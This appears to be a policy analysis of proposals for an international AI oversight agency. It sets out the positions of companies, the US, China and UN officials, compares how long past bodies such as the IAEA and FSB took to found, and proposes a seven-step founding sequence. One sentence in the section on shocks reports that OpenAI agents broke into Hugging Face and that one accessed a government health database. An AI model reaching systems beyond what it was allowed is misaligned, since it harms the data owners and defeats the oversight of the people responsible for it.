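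Altman has since described several different bodies. In 2024 he wanted a US-led coalition to stop authoritarian governments from taking the lead in AI (Fortune, 2024). At a summit in India in February 2026, he said the world might need something like the IAEA, able to respond quickly to change (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). In June, Altman and Pachocki wrote that an international organization should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026).

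The forum that Altman proposed in the Financial Times on 1 July would set standards, analyze risks, and give countries and companies that follow the rules access to the technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). It is a poor fit for the June plan because Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described it as a place for "the different democratic countries". That would leave out China, and no forum without China could slow development worldwide. In September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, promised to press for "compatible international approaches" to deciding when development should slow or stop. Similar national laws would meet that description without an international agency.

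Anthropic wrote in June that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Amodei seems to want a limited group of countries to cooperate on some matters and a wider agreement on others. He told G7 leaders that cooperation on access to frontier models and on the chip trade should exclude China, according to a CNBC source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). At the UN Security Council in September, he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify what others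 do.

OpenAI and Anthropic made their June statements while preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them reason both to look responsible and to resist any body that could delay a product.

Other companies are less enthusiastic. Zuckerberg rejected calls for a slowdown in September, and both he and Huang had already opposed an American standards body. Yet Huang joined the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU helped launch in July, alongside Anthropic's Jack Clark and Cohere's Aidan Gomez. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. Companies can easily support such a body because it makes no demands on their models.

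### What governments want

The United States opposes centralized international control of AI and has not softened its position. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that AI governance must be local because people's needs differ. In September 2026, at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety of frontier AI, he warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

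The American government does cooperate in groups it leads and in direct deals. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure chip and mineral supplies, had 24 signatories by the end of June. The State Department plans to test a system in Panama's ports that would record where chips come from and speed them through customs. The system is meant for trade, but a registry of AI chips would need similar records.

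On 17 June, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian, France. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he once chaired, an OpenAI official said in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to agree on rules and review one another. It can't fine or close a bank, but its members can do so in their own countries. The American government has no AI regulator with similar powers. China belongs to the FSB, so the comparison fits Amodei's club badly. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged leaders to accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society take part and someone can enforce the result.

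China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and wants developing countries to have more say. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that exclusive "small circles" would split technical standards and force countries to take sides, Xinhua reported. He invited more states to join the World AI Cooperation Organization. Russia's delegate also wanted governments to negotiate by consensus, but said each state should decide its own controls on AI (Xinhua).

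In November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The text affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together and would create no inspectors. The EU voted against it, arguing that the draft was an attempt to influence another UN process before talks there had begun, and Canada called its objections mainly procedural, so a vote against the draft did not necessarily mean opposition to an AI agency. The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

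European governments are more open to a worldwide body than the United States is. France's foreign minister asked the Security Council for a global governance mechanism within the UN, and several European leaders signed the September call to explore creating an institution that could enable verification. But the European Commission already serves as the EU's inspector, so the EU has less need of an agency for models sold in Europe.

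Developing countries mostly want access to AI and a say in its governance. Tanner and colleagues note that in the more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's Global Dialogue in July, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Participants at the Barbados summit in November proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power (Xinhua). They also wanted an initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. An agency that offered only inspections would not provide what many of its potential members care about most.

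### What UN officials want

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI considered an agency in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) but did not recommend one at that stage. It proposed the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, both of which now exist, as well as a fund and a small AI office. It added that states might later need an institution able to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious.

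Guterres has moved closer to that. In September 2026 he warned that isolated pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). In November he called for a framework within a year and suggested that countries start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He leaves open whether a new agency would provide the oversight.

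Rafael Grossi, the director general of the IAEA, is more skeptical, although his agency is the usual model. In July the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported, in its own words, that he opposed global control of AI. In the interview, Grossi said he was "not a big supporter" of what some call AI governance, because nobody could put everything happening in Russia, China and the United States "in one bag" and pretend to manage it. He wanted common criteria and minimum guarantees from the leading companies. The next day he added that final decisions should stay with humans. His objection applies much less to a body that counts chips at a few dozen sites than to one that would govern all of AI.

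Guterres's term ends on 31 December, and the Security Council had not agreed on a successor by 4 December, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Grossi was one of the candidates in September. Another candidate, Ivonne A-Baki, wanted states to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons (Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026)). The next secretary-general may therefore drop Guterres's deadline or ask for something stricter.

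| Who | Forum or common standards | International inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, led by the United States | Asked for them in 2023, less specific since |
| Anthropic | Yes, partly without China | Wants verification, form unclear |
| United States | Only in groups it leads or direct deals | No |
| China | Yes, through the UN and its own organization | None in its September statement |
| Russia | Yes, by consensus | No, each state sets its own controls |
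| Leaders who signed the September call | Yes | Would explore a body that enables verification |
| Guterres | Yes | Wants independent oversight, form open |
| Grossi | Common criteria, agreed with companies | Doubts that anyone can govern AI worldwide |

### How long six bodies took to found

The table includes the FSB and the FATF, which groups of leaders created by declaration, and the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which advises governments on energy policy. A body's "working" date is the day its treaty or interim agreement took effect. For the FSB it is the date of its first meeting, and for the FATF the date of its first recommendations.

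| Body | Proposed | Agreed | Working | Months | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | September 1944 | December 1944 | June 1945, provisionally | 9 | Treaty and interim agreement |
| IAEA | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 44 | Treaty |
| OPCW | April 1984 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 156 | Treaty |
| FATF | July 1989 | July 1989 | April 1990 | 9 | G7 declaration |
| FSB | November 2008 | April 2009 | June 2009 | 7 | G20 declaration |
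| IRENA | April 2008 | January 2009 | July 2010 | 27 | Treaty |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. The OPCW's starting date is when the first full American draft of the chemical weapons treaty appeared, although a working group had been meeting since 1980. IRENA's starting date is when the first preparatory conference took place in Berlin, but the idea goes back to a UN conference in 1981.

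An inspectorate can also exist for years before it inspects much. The IAEA's Board approved its first safeguards rules only in 1961. The OPCW, by contrast, began inspecting within weeks of opening, because a preparatory commission had spent four years writing procedures and training inspectors.

### Treaty, resolution or declaration

A treaty can give inspectors a lasting right of entry, but each state has to ratify it. In the United States, ratification normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, although Congress can approve some agreements by simple majorities. Even a popular treaty can fail at this stage. More than 50 countries signed the charter of an International Trade Organization in 1948, but the US Congress never approved it, and the organization never opened.

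The UN General Assembly can create a body by majority vote, as it did with the Global Dialogue on AI, but it can also let the body lapse. The dialogue's current mandate covers only one more meeting. The Assembly can't order a state to admit inspectors. The Security Council can order inspections, and did so in Iraq in 1991, but the United States, China or Russia could veto such an order for AI.

Leaders can found a body by declaration within months because their parliaments don't have to vote. The FATF, housed at the OECD, and the FSB, housed at the Bank for International Settlements, both began this way. This route would suit Altman's forum, but the forum would have no right to enter a data center unless a host government granted one.

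Governments founded ICAO by treaty but used an interim agreement to start work sooner. They signed both in Chicago in 1944. The American government accepted the interim agreement without a Senate vote, and a provisional organization with advisory powers opened the following June. The permanent organization replaced it in April 1947. The interim agreement would have expired after three years, so members could not postpone the treaty forever.

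### Who has to ratify

A treaty's entry-into-force clause sets how many states must ratify it before it takes effect, and sometimes which ones. The IAEA's statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. This ensured that some nuclear powers took part but gave none of them a veto. The chemical weapons treaty needed ratification by any 65 states. Once enough others had ratified, the United States faced losing its say in the new organization, and it ratified four days before the treaty took effect. The nuclear test ban treaty requires ratification by all 44 states it names, and it has still not taken effect.

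An AI treaty could set a different condition for each of the agency's functions to take effect. The agency could begin setting standards and reviewing national regulators after 20 countries had ratified, including three of the five that matter most for chips and frontier models. A limit on training would take effect only once both the United States and China had ratified, because neither would accept it without the other. Either country could then block the limit by not ratifying, but the agency could still begin its other work.

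### Crises and lead states

Governments usually needed both a shock and a state willing to lead before they founded an international agency. After the 2008 financial crisis, leaders created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) within months by enlarging a forum that the G7 had set up in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis. Governments can adopt a design much more easily during a crisis if it already exists.

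A leading state may also have to give something up. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised that the United States would destroy all its chemical weapons and never use them, even in retaliation, once the Chemical Weapons Convention was in force. He also dropped a demand to keep a small reserve until every state capable of making such weapons had joined. Negotiators finished the text the next year, after more than a decade of talks.

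Leaving out the hardest subject can also make an agency easier to found. At Chicago, Britain wanted an international body to allocate air routes, the United States wanted open competition, and Australia and New Zealand wanted international ownership of the main services. The conference left routes and fares mostly to later deals between pairs of countries and gave ICAO the technical work. The Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970.

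AI has already had some shocks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly that month, up from five four years earlier. But no leading state has offered to accept inspectors in return for a rival doing the same, and the US position did not change.

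### A founding sequence

Guterres's deadline leaves enough time for a declaration but probably not for a treaty. A forum proposed in December 2026 could be working by September 2027 if it were set up as quickly as the FATF or the FSB. A treaty body would open in August 2030 at the IAEA's pace. Any compute limit written at the start would be far out of date by then, so it belongs in an annex that the council can revise.

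A realistic sequence would begin with work that the United States already accepts:

1. **Share incident reports.** The United States and China could widen their agreement on incidents to other countries with frontier developers. They would first need a common definition of an incident, which Bengio asked the Security Council for. This step fails if governments report only what newspapers already know.
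2. **Declare a forum.** Leaders of the countries that host frontier developers or supply chips would set it up inside an existing organization, on terms that let others join later. The likeliest failure is that Washington insists on leading it and Beijing stays out. The forum would then be limited to writing standards.
3. **Practice inspections.** Each member would open one civilian data center to the others. Governments held trial inspections of their own chemical plants before they finished the chemical weapons treaty, and learned which procedures worked. Companies could stop this step by persuading their governments that visitors would steal trade secrets.
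4. **Draft the treaty in a small group.** Eight countries began drafting the IAEA's statute, 12 revised it, and 81 approved it. If developing countries see a finished text that offers them nothing, they may refuse to join, so the first draft should already include the shared computing power that they asked for in Barbados.
5. **Sign an interim agreement on the same day.** A preparatory commission would hire staff, write the inspection manual and collect the reserve fund. Governments might settle for the commission and never ratify the treaty, as some have with the nuclear test ban. An expiry date, like ICAO's, would force them to decide.
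6. **Bring the treaty into force in parts.** The agency would start with standards and reviews, then add the training limit when the United States and China had both ratified. If the Senate refused, the agency would remain a standards body, and its members should not describe it as a check on the race between the two countries.
7. **Inspect both leading countries in the same week.** Neither would then have to go first. If one turned the inspectors away, the other would probably suspend its own cooperation, so the treaty should give the host a few days to reverse its decision before the agency tells all members.
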